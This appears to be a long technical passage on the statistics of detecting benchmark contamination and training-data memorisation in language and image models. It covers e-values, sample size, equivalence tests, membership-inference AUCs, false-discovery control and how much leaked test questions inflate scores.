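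Fixing ξ before seeing the data solves the problem. Each density in the family of Sellke and colleagues has a total area of 1, so its average under the null is exactly 1. Any of them can serve as what Vovk and Wang call a calibrator, a function that turns p-values into e-values. With ξ = 1/2, the calibrator is

e-value = 1 / (2√p).

This gives 2.2 at p = 0.05, 5 at p = 0.01 and 50 at p = 0.0001, compared with bounds of 2.5, 8.0 and 399. Above p = 0.25 it is less than 1, so an unremarkable result counts slightly against contamination. Vovk and Wang also give a calibrator that averages over all values of ξ, which gives larger values for very small p-values. It gives 4.5 at p = 0.01 and about 118 at p = 0.0001.

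If the tests are independent, the product of their e-values is also an e-value. Suppose a tester checks a clean model on 20 independent benchmarks. Multiplying the largest Bayes factor from each test gives a product with a geometric mean of about 19, which would convert to a contamination confidence of 0.95. Multiplying the e-values from 1/(2√p) gives a product with a geometric mean of about 0.02. So the first method typically produces strong but misleading evidence that the model is contaminated, while the second typically favours the correct conclusion that it is clean. However, neither method works if all the tests share the same flaw, such as a rewriter that makes every set of reference questions harder.

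The probe's four metrics are not independent, because they use the same questions and the same model. Vovk and Wang show that the tester can still average the e-values, however they depend on each other. GPT-4o's scores of 0.855 and 0.790 on GSM8K correspond to p-values of about 0.015 and 0.027, and to e-values of 4.1 and 3.0. The average e-value is 3.6, which is weak evidence. Multiplying the two bounds instead would have given 22, or a confidence of 0.96.

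Averaging e-values is cautious, though. The tester converts an e-value back into a p-value by dividing 1 by it, so an e-value of 3.6 gives a p-value of only 0.28. A tester with two metrics who wants a single p-value would do better to double the smaller of the two p-values. This gives 0.03 and, like averaging e-values, requires no assumption about dependence. E-values are more useful for combining many tests, especially when the tester keeps adding benchmarks.

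### One gap, many scores

Data from Lan and colleagues suggest that contamination confidence does not measure both how likely contamination is and how severe it is, although they say it does. They took samples of different sizes from the olympiad problems used to train Qwen-Math and ran the probe on each. These are the results for accuracy.

| Questions | Original | Reference | Gap | Contamination confidence |
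|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.0% | 18.0% | 10.0 points | 0.578 |
| 100 | 28.0% | 18.0% | 10.0 points | 0.794 |
| 200 | 24.5% | 17.0% | 7.5 points | 0.888 |
| 500 | 26.0% | 17.8% | 8.2 points | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 10.0 points | 1.000 |

The model and its training are the same in every row, so the severity is too. A larger sample should give a more precise estimate of the severity, but here it moves the score steadily towards 1. Lan and colleagues use these results to judge how many questions each metric needs, which is sensible because that depends on the power of the test. The two probability metrics scored above 0.94 with 100 questions, accuracy needed between 200 and 500 for a clear result, and consistency needed about 1,000.

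The example with 500 pairs behaves in the same way. The next table keeps the proportions fixed and changes only the number of pairs.

| Pairs | Solved only as original / only as rewrite | Gap | 95% interval | One-sided p-value | Contamination confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 / 9 | 5 points | −4.3 to 14.3 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 70 / 45 | 5 points | 0.8 to 9.2 | 0.013 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 700 / 450 | 5 points | 3.7 to 6.3 | about 10⁻¹³ | 1.00 |

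Comparing scores across studies with different sample sizes can put models in the wrong order. GPT-4o scored 0.855 with an accuracy gap of only 2.7 points on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The deliberately contaminated Qwen-Math had a gap of 10 points but scored 0.578, because its sample had only 50 questions.

If every model answers the same number of questions, a larger gap usually gives a higher score, so the score can roughly rank models. But the score soon reaches its maximum. On the MATH training questions, DeepSeek-Math had a gap of 16.4 points for the original wording and 9.3 for the paraphrases, and both gaps gave a score of 1.000.

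Even the gap is a limited measure of severity. When Qwen-Math answered without showing its working, its accuracy was 12.4 points higher on the original GSM8K questions than on the references, which gives a confidence score of 1.000. When it showed its working, its accuracy was 0.4 points lower on the originals, which gives a score of 0.500. Developers normally report accuracy with working, so the first gap is evidence of memorisation but doesn't show that a published result is inflated.

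The bound also ignores sample size, which affects how strong the evidence from a given p-value is. Suppose that clean models have a gap of exactly zero, and that the gaps of contaminated models follow the upper half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If answers differ between the two forms as often as in the example, a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of 5.0 points on 500 pairs, 1.6 points on 5,000 and 0.5 points on 50,000. The actual Bayes factors are about 5.5, 2.0 and 0.6, but contamination confidence is 0.89 in all three cases. With 50,000 pairs, the result is evidence for a clean model, because contaminated models would rarely have a gap as small as half a point. Sellke notes that Bayesian calibrations of p-values typically depend on the sample size, whereas this bound does not. Sellke and colleagues recommend a full Bayesian analysis, or a related method, whenever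 the tester can specify the alternative.

Reporting the p-value, the gap and its interval separately avoids these problems. In the example with 100 pairs, the interval shows that the gap could be as large as 14 points, so the test was too small to be conclusive, but a score of 0.53 could be mistaken for evidence of no contamination. With 5,000 pairs, the interval shows that the gap is close to 5 points, but the score of 1.00 would be the same if the gap were 30 points. Lan and colleagues print an effect size beside the score in some tables, which is more informative than the score alone.

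In *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) propose another alternative to reporting only a p-value, which is to report the odds that a rejection of the null hypothesis is correct. If contamination is as likely as not before the test, these odds are the test's power divided by its false-positive rate. For the recognition quiz with a threshold of 33 out of 100, they are about 11 to 1 if a contaminated model has memorised ten of the items, but only about 4 to 1 if it has memorised five. A tester can calculate these odds before running the quiz and add items if the odds are too low.

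## What a value near chance means

A score near chance has at least four explanations. The developer may not have trained the model on the material. The model may have trained on it without memorising any of it. It may have memorised the material in a way that this score doesn't detect. Or the test may have had too little data to distinguish a contaminated model from a clean one.

A tester who gets a value near chance can check whether the test missed memorisation by trying a more sensitive score and calculating the test's power. It is much harder to tell whether the model never saw an item or trained on it and kept nothing, because the model behaves the same way in both cases. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a benchmark result is inflated, but it does matter to someone asking whether the developer trained on the item.

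### Leaked questions that one detector missed

Omer Sela's *No Memorization, No Detection* shows how badly a score can miss known contamination. Sela fine-tuned three small Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, on questions from GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval (a set of 164 Python problems). For GSM8K and MATH, the training data consisted of 300 ordinary questions and 100 "leaked" ones, which Sela inserted one, five or ten times. Sela held out another 100 questions. Each detector had to separate the leaked questions from the held-out ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

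Sela also varied how many weights the training could adjust. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, which number 405 million in the largest model. LoRA adjusts only some added weights, and a setting called the rank controls how many. For the largest model, rank 8 gave about 0.8 million adjustable weights and rank 256 gave about 25 million.

The detector, CDD, measures how similar a model's answers are to one another. It generates one answer by always taking the most probable token, then samples 50 more at a temperature of 0.8. The score is the share of those 50 that are nearly identical to the first, meaning that they differ from it by at most about five token edits per 100 tokens. Sela compared CDD with two scores that use the model's probabilities for the question itself. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the text, and Min-k% uses only the 20% of tokens to which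 the model assigned the lowest probabilities.

These are the accuracies for the largest model on GSM8K, after three passes over the training data.

| Fine-tuning | Copies of each leaked question | CDD | Perplexity | Min-k% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1 | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5 | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10 | 51% | 78% | 77% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 1 | 50% | 75% | 74% |
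| LoRA, rank 256 | 5 | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 10 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Full | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Full | 5 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Full | 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

CDD was at chance in six of the nine rows. After full fine-tuning on five copies, perplexity separated the leaked questions from the held-out ones perfectly, while CDD did no better than guessing. Repeating the test would not have revealed the problem. With ten copies at rank 8, CDD's accuracy averaged 50.2% over nine random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

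The lowest perplexity figures are less impressive than they look because Sela chose each threshold on the same questions used to measure accuracy, which raises the chance level. With 100 questions on each side, the best threshold for a meaningless score would be right about 54% of the time on average, and would reach 58% in about one trial in 13. Choosing thresholds this way did not raise CDD's accuracy at rank 8, because nearly all its scores were zero. The effect is far too small to explain the figures of 75% and above.

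With ten copies, raising the rank from 8 to 256 increased CDD's accuracy from 51% to 92%. Longer training had a similar effect, with rank 8 also reaching 92% after 20 passes over the data. The transition is steep, but there are some intermediate results, contrary to Sela's description of an abrupt change with no zone in which CDD partly works. At rank 256, with ten copies and 20 passes, accuracy was 64% for the smallest model, 77% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. More capacity didn't always help. On MATH with ten copies, CDD was right 83% of the time at rank 256 but only 51% after full fine-tuning, although perplexity was right 98% of the time on that fully fine-tuned model.

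The single-copy results matter most in practice, because a leaked benchmark may well appear only once in the training data. Across the three benchmarks and three kinds of fine-tuning, CDD's accuracy on single copies was between 50% and 53%. Perplexity did better, but even its results may overstate what a tester could detect after one exposure, because the model was trained on each "single" copy three times, once in each pass over the data.

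Sela calls these cases contamination without memorisation because the models didn't reproduce the leaked text. On a broader definition, most of these models had memorised something about the leaked questions, because perplexity could distinguish those questions from similar unseen ones. CDD was the wrong test for this broader kind of memorisation.

Sela warns against extending the results to larger models, where even a low rank gives millions of adjustable weights. But *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same ordering in OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On data the developer is known to have used, CDD had an average AUC of 0.52 and perplexity 0.65. Golchin and Surdeanu's recognition quiz averaged 0.49. A tester with access to the model's probabilities should therefore try a likelihood score before reporting no sign of contamination.

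### The Zero-CoT Probe near 0.5

Contamination confidence can be almost the same for contaminated and clean material. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K questions it had trained on, Lan and colleagues got scores of 0.500 for accuracy, 0.523 for first-token probability and 0.645 for all-token probability. With the normal probe, the highest score for the two fine-tuned models on held-out questions was 0.638.

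Scores of 0.645 and 0.638 are not unusual for a clean model. If the p-values of clean models are uniform, about 63% of their scores are exactly 0.5, about 10% are above 0.62 and about 5% are above 0.71. Among eight independent clean results, at least one would reach 0.638 about half the time.

Seven of Lan and colleagues' eight scores for held-out questions were above 0.5, while uniform p-values would give about three. This could easily be chance, because the four metrics use the same questions and so give only two independent sets of results. Averaging over three runs also makes a score of exactly 0.5 rarer. Slightly harder reference questions would also produce this pattern. On the unseen GSM1K questions, three of the eight scores were above 0.5, as expected.

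The probe gave GPT-5.1 scores between 0.509 and 0.550 on GSM8K and MATH-500, much lower than GPT-4o's. Lan and colleagues say that they don't know why and that they are making no claim about GPT-5.1's training data. This caution is right, because the results don't establish that the two models differ. On GSM8K, GPT-5.1's accuracy gap was 1.2 points, and its score implies a 95% interval from about −1 to 4 points, which includes GPT-4o's gap of 2.7. On MATH-500, GPT-5.1's gap was 2.0 points, with an interval from about −2 to 6, which includes GPT-4o's gap of 5.1.

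They are less cautious about Qwen3, which scored between 0.501 and 0.590 on GSM8K, and say these scores strongly suggest that the test questions are clean for that model. The evidence is somewhat better than for GPT-5.1 because it includes the two probability metrics, which are more sensitive. But the interval for Qwen3's accuracy gap still reaches about 3 points, and a model that had trained on the questions but retained little would also be likely to score near chance.

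### How often a small test misses a real gap

The meaning of a score of 0.5 depends heavily on the number of questions. In the earlier example of original and rewritten questions, the model got exactly one version right in 23% of the pairs. If this share stays the same and contamination raises accuracy on the originals by 5 points, a one-sided paired test at the 5% level would give the results in the next table. The last column gives the smallest gap the test would detect 80% of the time.

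| Pairs | Chance of detecting a 5-point gap | Chance of a score of exactly 0.5 | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 24% | 12 points |
| 500 | 75% | 2% | 5.3 points |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 3.8 points |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | almost zero | 1.7 points |

With 100 pairs, the standard error is √(0.23/100), or about 4.8 points. The observed gap must be at least 1.645 times that, or 7.9 points, to be significant, so the test usually misses a true gap of 5 points. With a true gap of that size, the p-value is above 0.37 about one time in four, and the contaminated model then gets a score of exactly 0.5.

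With 100 pairs, a clean model gets a contamination confidence of exactly 0.5 only 2.6 times as often as the contaminated one (63% against 24%), so a tester who began with a 50% probability of contamination should lower it only to about 27%. With 500 pairs, a clean model gets 0.5 about 28 times as often, and the probability falls to about 3%. The same score of 0.5 is therefore good evidence against a 5-point gap with 500 pairs, but not with 100.

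Lan and colleagues deliberately contaminated Qwen-Math and measured its consistency score on samples of different sizes. The score was exactly 0.500 with 50 and 100 questions, 0.632 with 200, 0.590 with 500 and 0.986 with 1,000.

### Testing for absence

A test that fails to reject "no gap" hasn't shown that there is no gap. To support a claim of absence, the tester can reverse the hypotheses. In an equivalence test, the tester chooses the smallest gap that would matter, called the margin, and the null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least that large. Rejecting this null supports the claim that the gap is smaller than the margin. (A full equivalence test also checks for a large gap in the other direction, but only an advantage on the originals suggests contamination.) The procedure is short:

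1. Choose the margin before seeing the results.
2. Measure the gap and its standard error.
3. Add 1.645 standard errors to the gap, which gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.
4. If this upper limit is below the margin, report that the gap is smaller than the margin. Otherwise, report that the test was inconclusive.

If the model does equally well on both versions, the observed gap is zero, and its upper limit is 7.9 points with 100 pairs, 3.5 with 500 and 1.1 with 5,000. A tester with 500 pairs can therefore rule out a gap of 5 points but not one of 3 points. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point gap when the model is clean, the tester needs about 1,600 pairs. A 1-point gap requires about 14,000, which is more questions than most benchmarks contain.

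The smallest detectable gap is most useful before the test, when the tester can still add questions. After the test, the confidence interval is more informative. Calculating the power to detect the observed gap, as some researchers do instead, only restates the p-value.

The upper limit should also allow for errors in matching difficulty. If the rewritten questions are 2 points easier than the originals, a contaminated model with a 2-point advantage will show no gap. A tester who can't exclude such a difference should add 2 points to the upper limit, which raises it from 3.5 to 5.5 points in the example with 500 pairs.

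Even a successful equivalence test does not show whether the developer trained on the benchmark. For example, with enough questions, such a test would correctly show that training on GSM8K questions had not raised Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy with reasoning by much.

A positive control is more useful for a claim about training. The tester trains a similar model on part of the benchmark, with a realistic number of copies, and runs the same test on it. If the test detects the planted questions in the control, a near-chance result for the model under test is much stronger evidence that it was not trained on the benchmark. Sela's experiments were in effect a series of positive controls, and CDD failed most of them. The control should also go through the same kinds of later training as the model under test, because this can weaken the signals that detectors rely on. That seems to have happened with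 the distilled Qwen models that recited few problems.

### AUC near 0.5 in membership tests

In 2024, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* suggested that membership tests barely work on pretrained models. It covered five scores and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the AUC was below 0.6 for every kind of text except GitHub code. This appeared to be partly because developers usually train for only about one pass over the data. The AUC rose steadily as models made more passes.

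Fu and colleagues also found AUCs close to 0.5 on pretraining data, but their results on fine-tuning data varied widely. For a medical model on one dataset, the perplexity of each text's first 200 tokens gave an AUC of 0.994, while the first 50 tokens alone gave 0.625. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning, in which the opening tokens serve as a prompt that the model doesn't explicitly learn to predict. A tester who scored only those tokens would have missed most of the evidence.

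They also warn that a model could learn a benchmark's general patterns well enough to get an artificially high score without any membership test detecting it.

Cleaner comparisons have since produced some results even closer to 0.5. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Pythia models at a checkpoint partway through training. It compared text the models had already seen with text that came later in the same shuffled order, so the two sets should differ only in membership. For six scores and five model sizes, the AUCs were between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5.

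Other training data has been easy to detect. Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members by word frequencies, and by date and quality where they could, so closely that a classifier using only the words stayed within 0.02 of chance. The best membership score had an average AUC of 0.68, but results varied widely by dataset. The more effective scores averaged 0.50 on academic papers and 0.88 on GSM8K questions, where one score reached 0.99 on the 32B model. The number of copies doesn't explain the difference, since web pages that appeared nine times in the training data had an AUC of 0.62, while MATH problems that appeared 1.5 times on average had an AUC of 0.74.

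An AUC near 0.5 is therefore much more informative for some kinds of material than for others. On GSM8K, it would be fairly strong evidence that a model similar to the 32B OLMo 2 had not trained on the questions in the same way. It would be almost no evidence either way for academic papers, because the scores were at chance even for papers the model had certainly trained on.

Whether a result is near chance also depends on the score used. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.6 for scores that use only the fine-tuned model, and an average of 0.826 for a new score on the same task. Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA can also detect membership in a pretrained model's training data better than simple scores do.

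An AUC that is useless for judging a single text can still be strong evidence about a collection. Recent tests therefore pool weak signals from many texts, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025). An AUC of 0.52 from 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members has a standard error of about 0.013 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.06. The same AUC from 10,000 of each has a standard error of about 0.004 and a p-value below one in a million. As with any pooled test, a slight mismatch between the two sets could produce the same result.

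### A few memorised items among many

Because AUC is an average, a value near chance can hide strong memorisation of a few items. For the largest Pythia model in the checkpoint study, the loss had an AUC of 0.506 with a standard error of 0.013, so the 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 0.53. At the upper end, about 6% of the members could score above every non-member while the rest were at chance.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the loss flagged only 0.7% of members, so it is very unlikely that the model had strongly memorised enough of them to raise that figure to 6% or more. The test could still miss much rarer memorisation. If the model has strongly memorised one text in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. Wang and colleagues also note that the scores may still work on some subsets of the data, such as GitHub code.

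The two measures conflict in one of their results. On the smallest model, a score called MoPe had an AUC of 0.487 but flagged 2.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. This may well be luck. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, chance would produce a rate that high a little under 1% of the time, but the study covered 30 combinations of score and model. MoPe's rate was also lower on all the larger models.

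Accuracy gaps can hide memorised items in the same way. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to ten of a benchmark's 500 questions, and would otherwise have got 70% of those ten right. Memorisation then gives it three extra correct answers, which raises its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. A paired test would need about 40,000 questions to detect a gap that small 80% of the time.

A tester looking for a few memorised items should therefore count the items that score above a strict threshold set on matched controls. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per item, a clean model would have at least one flag among 500 questions about 39% of the time, so one flag is weak evidence of memorisation. But if all ten memorised questions scored above the threshold, the probability of a clean model producing that many false alarms would be less than one in a billion, provided errors on different questions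 are independent.

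## What a high value does and does not show

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the model is clean, so a small p-value is not the probability that the model is clean. The probability that a flagged model is clean also depends on the test's power and on how common contamination is.

Suppose a tester checks 100 combinations of model and benchmark, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 75% power. A test on 500 original and rewritten questions has roughly this power when the true gap is 5 points. The table gives the average number of flags.

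| Contaminated combinations, out of 100 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.5 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 20 | 15 | 4 | 21% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 77% |

If 20 combinations are contaminated, about 4 of the 19 flags are false. If only two are contaminated, about 5 of the 6 or 7 flags are false, even though every flag has a p-value below 0.05. Lan and colleagues' contamination confidence assumes that half of the combinations are contaminated, the most favourable case in the table.

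These shares are averages over all flags, and the flags nearest the threshold are much less reliable. If 20 combinations are contaminated and each has a true gap of 5 points, a p-value just below 0.05 comes from a clean combination about 57% of the time. For a p-value near 0.001, the figure is about 4%.

The calculation also assumes that the false-positive rate is 5%. If the rewritten questions are 2 points harder than the originals, the same test flags about 23% of clean combinations, and about half of all its flags are false even when 20 combinations are contaminated. Rezaei and Liu describe a similar problem in forensic science. Firearm examiners had a false-positive rate of 0.02% in studies where the gun that fired the ammunition was always among the candidates. In a similar study without that guarantee, the rate was 1.5%.

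### Many tests at once

If a tester runs 16 independent tests on clean models, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a p-value must be below about 0.003 to count as a flag. This keeps the chance of any false flag below 5%, but in the example with 500 question pairs, it reduces the power to detect a 5-point gap from 75% to 34%.

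A tester who can tolerate a few false flags may prefer to limit the false-discovery rate, which is the average share of flags that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Choose a rate q, such as 5%, and sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank k a limit of q × k/m.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and flag every test up to that rank.

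Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.017, 0.019, 0.032, 0.048, 0.13, 0.34, 0.52 and 0.81. The last four are far above their limits, and the table shows the first six.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.025 | No | No |
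| 6 | 0.048 | 0.030 | No | No |

The procedure flags four tests. The test at rank 3 misses its own limit but is still flagged because a test ranked below it meets its limit. The tester would have flagged six tests without any correction and only two with the Bonferroni correction.

The 5% is an average over many batches of tests, and a batch with no flags counts as 0% false. This matters when contamination is rare. If two of 100 combinations were contaminated, the procedure would flag nothing about two-thirds of the time. In the batches where it did flag something, about 14% of the flags would be false on average.

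#### Shared controls and related scores

Cooper and colleagues warn that the guarantee of their conformal test applies to one item at a time. When a tester checks many items, it doesn't limit the false-discovery rate or the chance of at least one false flag. The p-values are also not independent if the items share one set of controls. If those controls score unusually low, every p-value comes out too small.

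*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid under this kind of dependence, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give the result in textbook form in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). But this guarantee, like the certified rate for a single item, is an average over draws of the controls, so one unlucky draw can still produce many false flags at once.

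The number of controls also matters more when there are many items. To flag only one question out of 500 at a 5% false-discovery rate, the tester needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which requires at least 9,999 controls. With 999 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure can flag only ten or more questions, or none.

Different scores computed from the same answers are usually correlated. If four scores are each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false flag is about 19% if they are independent and 5% if they always agree. Bonferroni is valid in either case, but stricter than necessary when the scores nearly duplicate each other. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually safe when scores rise and fall together, but not under every kind of dependence. A stricter version divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 2.9 for ten tests, and is always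 valid. In the example, it would flag only the p-value of 0.001.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) applies false-discovery control to lists of suspected training items. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a fair comparison requires one cleaned benchmark for all the models. Merging a separate list for each model, each held to a 5% error rate, would not keep the merged list at 5%. Suppose ten lists each contain the same 19 memorised questions and one wrongly flagged question, different in each list. Each list has a 5% error rate, but the merged list has 19 memorised questions and ten wrongly flagged ones, so about a third of it is wrong.

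### An audit of 61 images

Majhi and Bagchi applied these methods to single images from the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, unlike their swap test, which applies to a whole model. They used MemBench, a benchmark of prompts that make the generator reproduce particular training images. Other researchers had confirmed this by reverse image search. Majhi and Bagchi could still retrieve 61 of the original images. For each one, they generated images from its prompts, typically 21, and took the median similarity to the original as the score. The controls were training images of the same kind that the model had not memorised.

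Choosing the null baseline was the difficult part, and two plausible choices gave badly wrong results. One tested whether the generated images resembled their own original more than they resembled random images. A caption describes its image, so a picture generated from the caption will tend to resemble the original even if the model never memorised it. When Majhi and Bagchi ran this test on 2,365 controls, it produced 596 false discoveries, despite a nominal false-discovery rate of 5%. The right baseline scored the images generated from each control caption against that caption's own original.

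The other faulty baseline came from treating generated images as independent. Majhi and Bagchi pooled single images generated from many control captions, drew 21 scores at random from the pool and took the median. Some captions give higher similarity than others, but mixing them averages out this difference. The resulting medians had a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.050 for medians that each came from a single caption. The null baseline was therefore about a third as wide as it should have been, and the audit flagged 47 of the 61 images. A tester who treats three runs of 500 questions as 1,500 independent results makes the same kind of mistake.

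With 300 control captions and 12 generated images for each, the audit certified 36 of the 61 images at a 5% false-discovery rate. On average, fewer than two of the 36 should be false. Majhi and Bagchi also ran 20,000 random splits in which they treated 61 of the controls as suspects and compared them with the other 239. The audit certified at least one control in only 0.01% of the splits. The 25 images that it did not certify scored slightly higher as a group than the controls (p = 0.014), which suggests that the model had memorised some of them weakly.

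The audit also changed the assessment of mitigations, methods meant to stop the generator from copying. MemBench's rule counts an image as memorised if any generated image has a similarity above 0.5. Majhi and Bagchi reran the memorised prompts and the control captions under each mitigation.

| Mitigation | Images certified by the audit | Images flagged by the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 |
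| Random words added to the prompt | 11 | 22 |
| Random numbers added to the prompt | 10 | 22 |
| Rescaled attention to the prompt | 6 | 17 |
| Adjusted prompt encoding, standard setting | 0 | 21 |
| Adjusted prompt encoding, stronger setting | 0 | 9 |

Most mitigations roughly halve memorisation as measured by the fixed rule. In the audit, between two-thirds and all of the certified images lose their certification. This can happen without a real fall in copying, so Majhi and Bagchi also compared the scores directly. All 36 images had lower median similarity under every mitigation, while the controls hardly changed.

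The median column, however, shows what the generator typically does, while the fixed rule responds to a single close copy. Under the mitigations, most of the images that only the rule flagged still produced close copies occasionally. An audit based on the median would miss these copies, which may matter to someone worried about copyright. When Majhi and Bagchi used controls to set a threshold for the maximum similarity, the audit certified about 46 images with no mitigation applied. The fixed rule's main fault was therefore its lack of an error rate, not its use of the maximum.

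### Choices made after seeing the results

A correction for multiple tests works only if it counts every test that the tester could have reported. Suppose a tester gives the 100-item recognition quiz to a guessing model with five different prompts and reports the best result. The model gets at least 33 right on a single quiz about 4% of the time, but on the best of five independent quizzes about 20% of the time. Trying several prefix lengths, temperatures or scores also raises the chance of a false positive. A tester who tries five prefix lengths and four scores has 20 chances to find a p-value below 0.05, although these amount to fewer than 20 independent chances because the scores are correlated.

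*Which leakage types actually matter?* studied ordinary machine learning on 2,047 datasets and found that choosing a model after looking at its test results raised the AUC by about 0.04. Membership tests on pretraining data often have an AUC below 0.6, so an increase of that size could account for much of their apparent success.

Thresholds tuned on the evaluation data cause a similar problem. Dekoninck and colleagues note that most of the detectors they compared with their own need a separate threshold for each model and benchmark, and that setting it requires questions known to be clean. For this they used the half of each benchmark that they had kept out of training. Testers would rarely have such questions in practice, so the detection rates for those methods are best cases.

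*Excess Separability* examines detectors that train a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activations. If the analyst reports how much better the probe does than a control, the false-positive rate depends on the size of the control. Resampling the questions without refitting the probe also makes the result look more precise than it is.

Trying several prompts is legitimate if the tester treats the controls the same way. If an item's score is its best result over five prompts, each control's score should also be its best over the same five. The baseline then includes the advantage gained by picking the best result. Cooper and colleagues allow this, as long as the choice of procedure doesn't depend on any of the scores.

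Before running the test, the tester should write down:

- the null hypothesis, the unit of the claim (a question, a book or a whole benchmark) and the smallest effect that would matter;
- the model version, prompts, prefix length, temperature and number of samples;
- the source, number and cleaning rules of the controls;
- the main score and its threshold, with a list of every other test and the correction for it;
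- the number of questions, and when to stop adding more.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* gives an example of such a plan. It uses calibration data to pick the best score, treats the others as secondary with a correction for how many there are, and runs the test against 250 previously unused clean items. Testers who don't know which score will work can do the same by exploring on half of their questions and testing on the other half.

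An audit's result can depend on whether it tests for copying from one training image or from a set of them. Majhi and Bagchi also audited Stable Diffusion 2, which tends to copy layouts shared by many training images, such as one room photographed with different floors. The audit certified none of 164 images when it compared each prompt's output with the one image matched to its caption, but it selected 189 of 197 prompts when it compared the output with all the candidate images. The second result fits how the model copies, but Majhi and Bagchi present it with caveats because most of the candidates were pictures of flooring and the controls were not. A tester who switched to the second comparison only because the first found nothing would need to confirm the result on new prompts.

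### From a trace to an inflated score

Even a correct flag may be weak evidence that contamination raised the benchmark score. The clearest evidence for this comes from *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small models from scratch with between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in their training data. A single copy substantially lowered the models' loss on the test questions. But with up to ten copies, accuracy stayed close to that of clean models, then jumped to its maximum at around 100 copies. A likelihood test could therefore detect contamination from one to ten copies, even though it had barely changed the score.

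When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the questions or changed the numbers, even heavily contaminated models got almost none right. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, and the uncontaminated models could solve almost no problems either. The experiment therefore shows how memorisation inflates the score of a model with almost no mathematical ability, but not how much it would add to a capable model's score.

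Multiple-choice benchmarks can be more sensitive to contamination. In the Hubble experiments, Wei and colleagues found that a single copy in the training data raised accuracy on three benchmarks, two of them multiple-choice. A model answering a multiple-choice question needs only a slight preference for the right option, whereas a model solving a MATH problem from memory has to reproduce a long solution correctly. The contaminated models did little or no better on questions from the same benchmarks that Wei and colleagues had left out of the training data.

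*The Contamination Paradox* (2025) attributes the differences between such studies mainly to model size and dose, meaning the share of the training data that consists of test questions. In the experiments on MATH, one copy of the test set made up about 0.2% of the smallest model's training data and 0.02% of the largest's. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, one copy would make up about 0.00001%. A few copies may therefore have much less effect on a commercial model, unless the developer adds them late in training or during fine-tuning.

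#### How many points contamination can add

In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used pairs of Hubble models that differed only in whether the training data included test questions. They simulated 500-question tests in which 30% of the questions had leaked, and measured how far the contaminated model's score was from the clean model's. These are the typical errors on MMLU, before and after a correction described below.

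| Leaked questions | Copies of each | Error in the raw score | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Random | 16 | 6.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Random | 64 or 256 | 13.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Easy | 64 or 256 | 0.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Medium | 64 or 256 | 10.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Hard | 64 or 256 | 29.2 points | 15.4 points |

With 64 or more copies of each leaked question, simple likelihood scores separated leaked questions from clean ones with AUCs of at least 0.99. Yet leakage raised the model's score by anywhere from half a point to 29 points, depending on which questions had leaked. The model would have answered the easy questions correctly anyway, so memorising them added almost nothing to its score.

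Fine-tuning on benchmarks can also raise scores unevenly. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) added three copies of six benchmarks to the fine-tuning data of a model with 7 billion parameters. The average score was 10.8 points higher than after fine-tuning on clean data alone. The gain was 18 points on one mathematics competition and zero on another.

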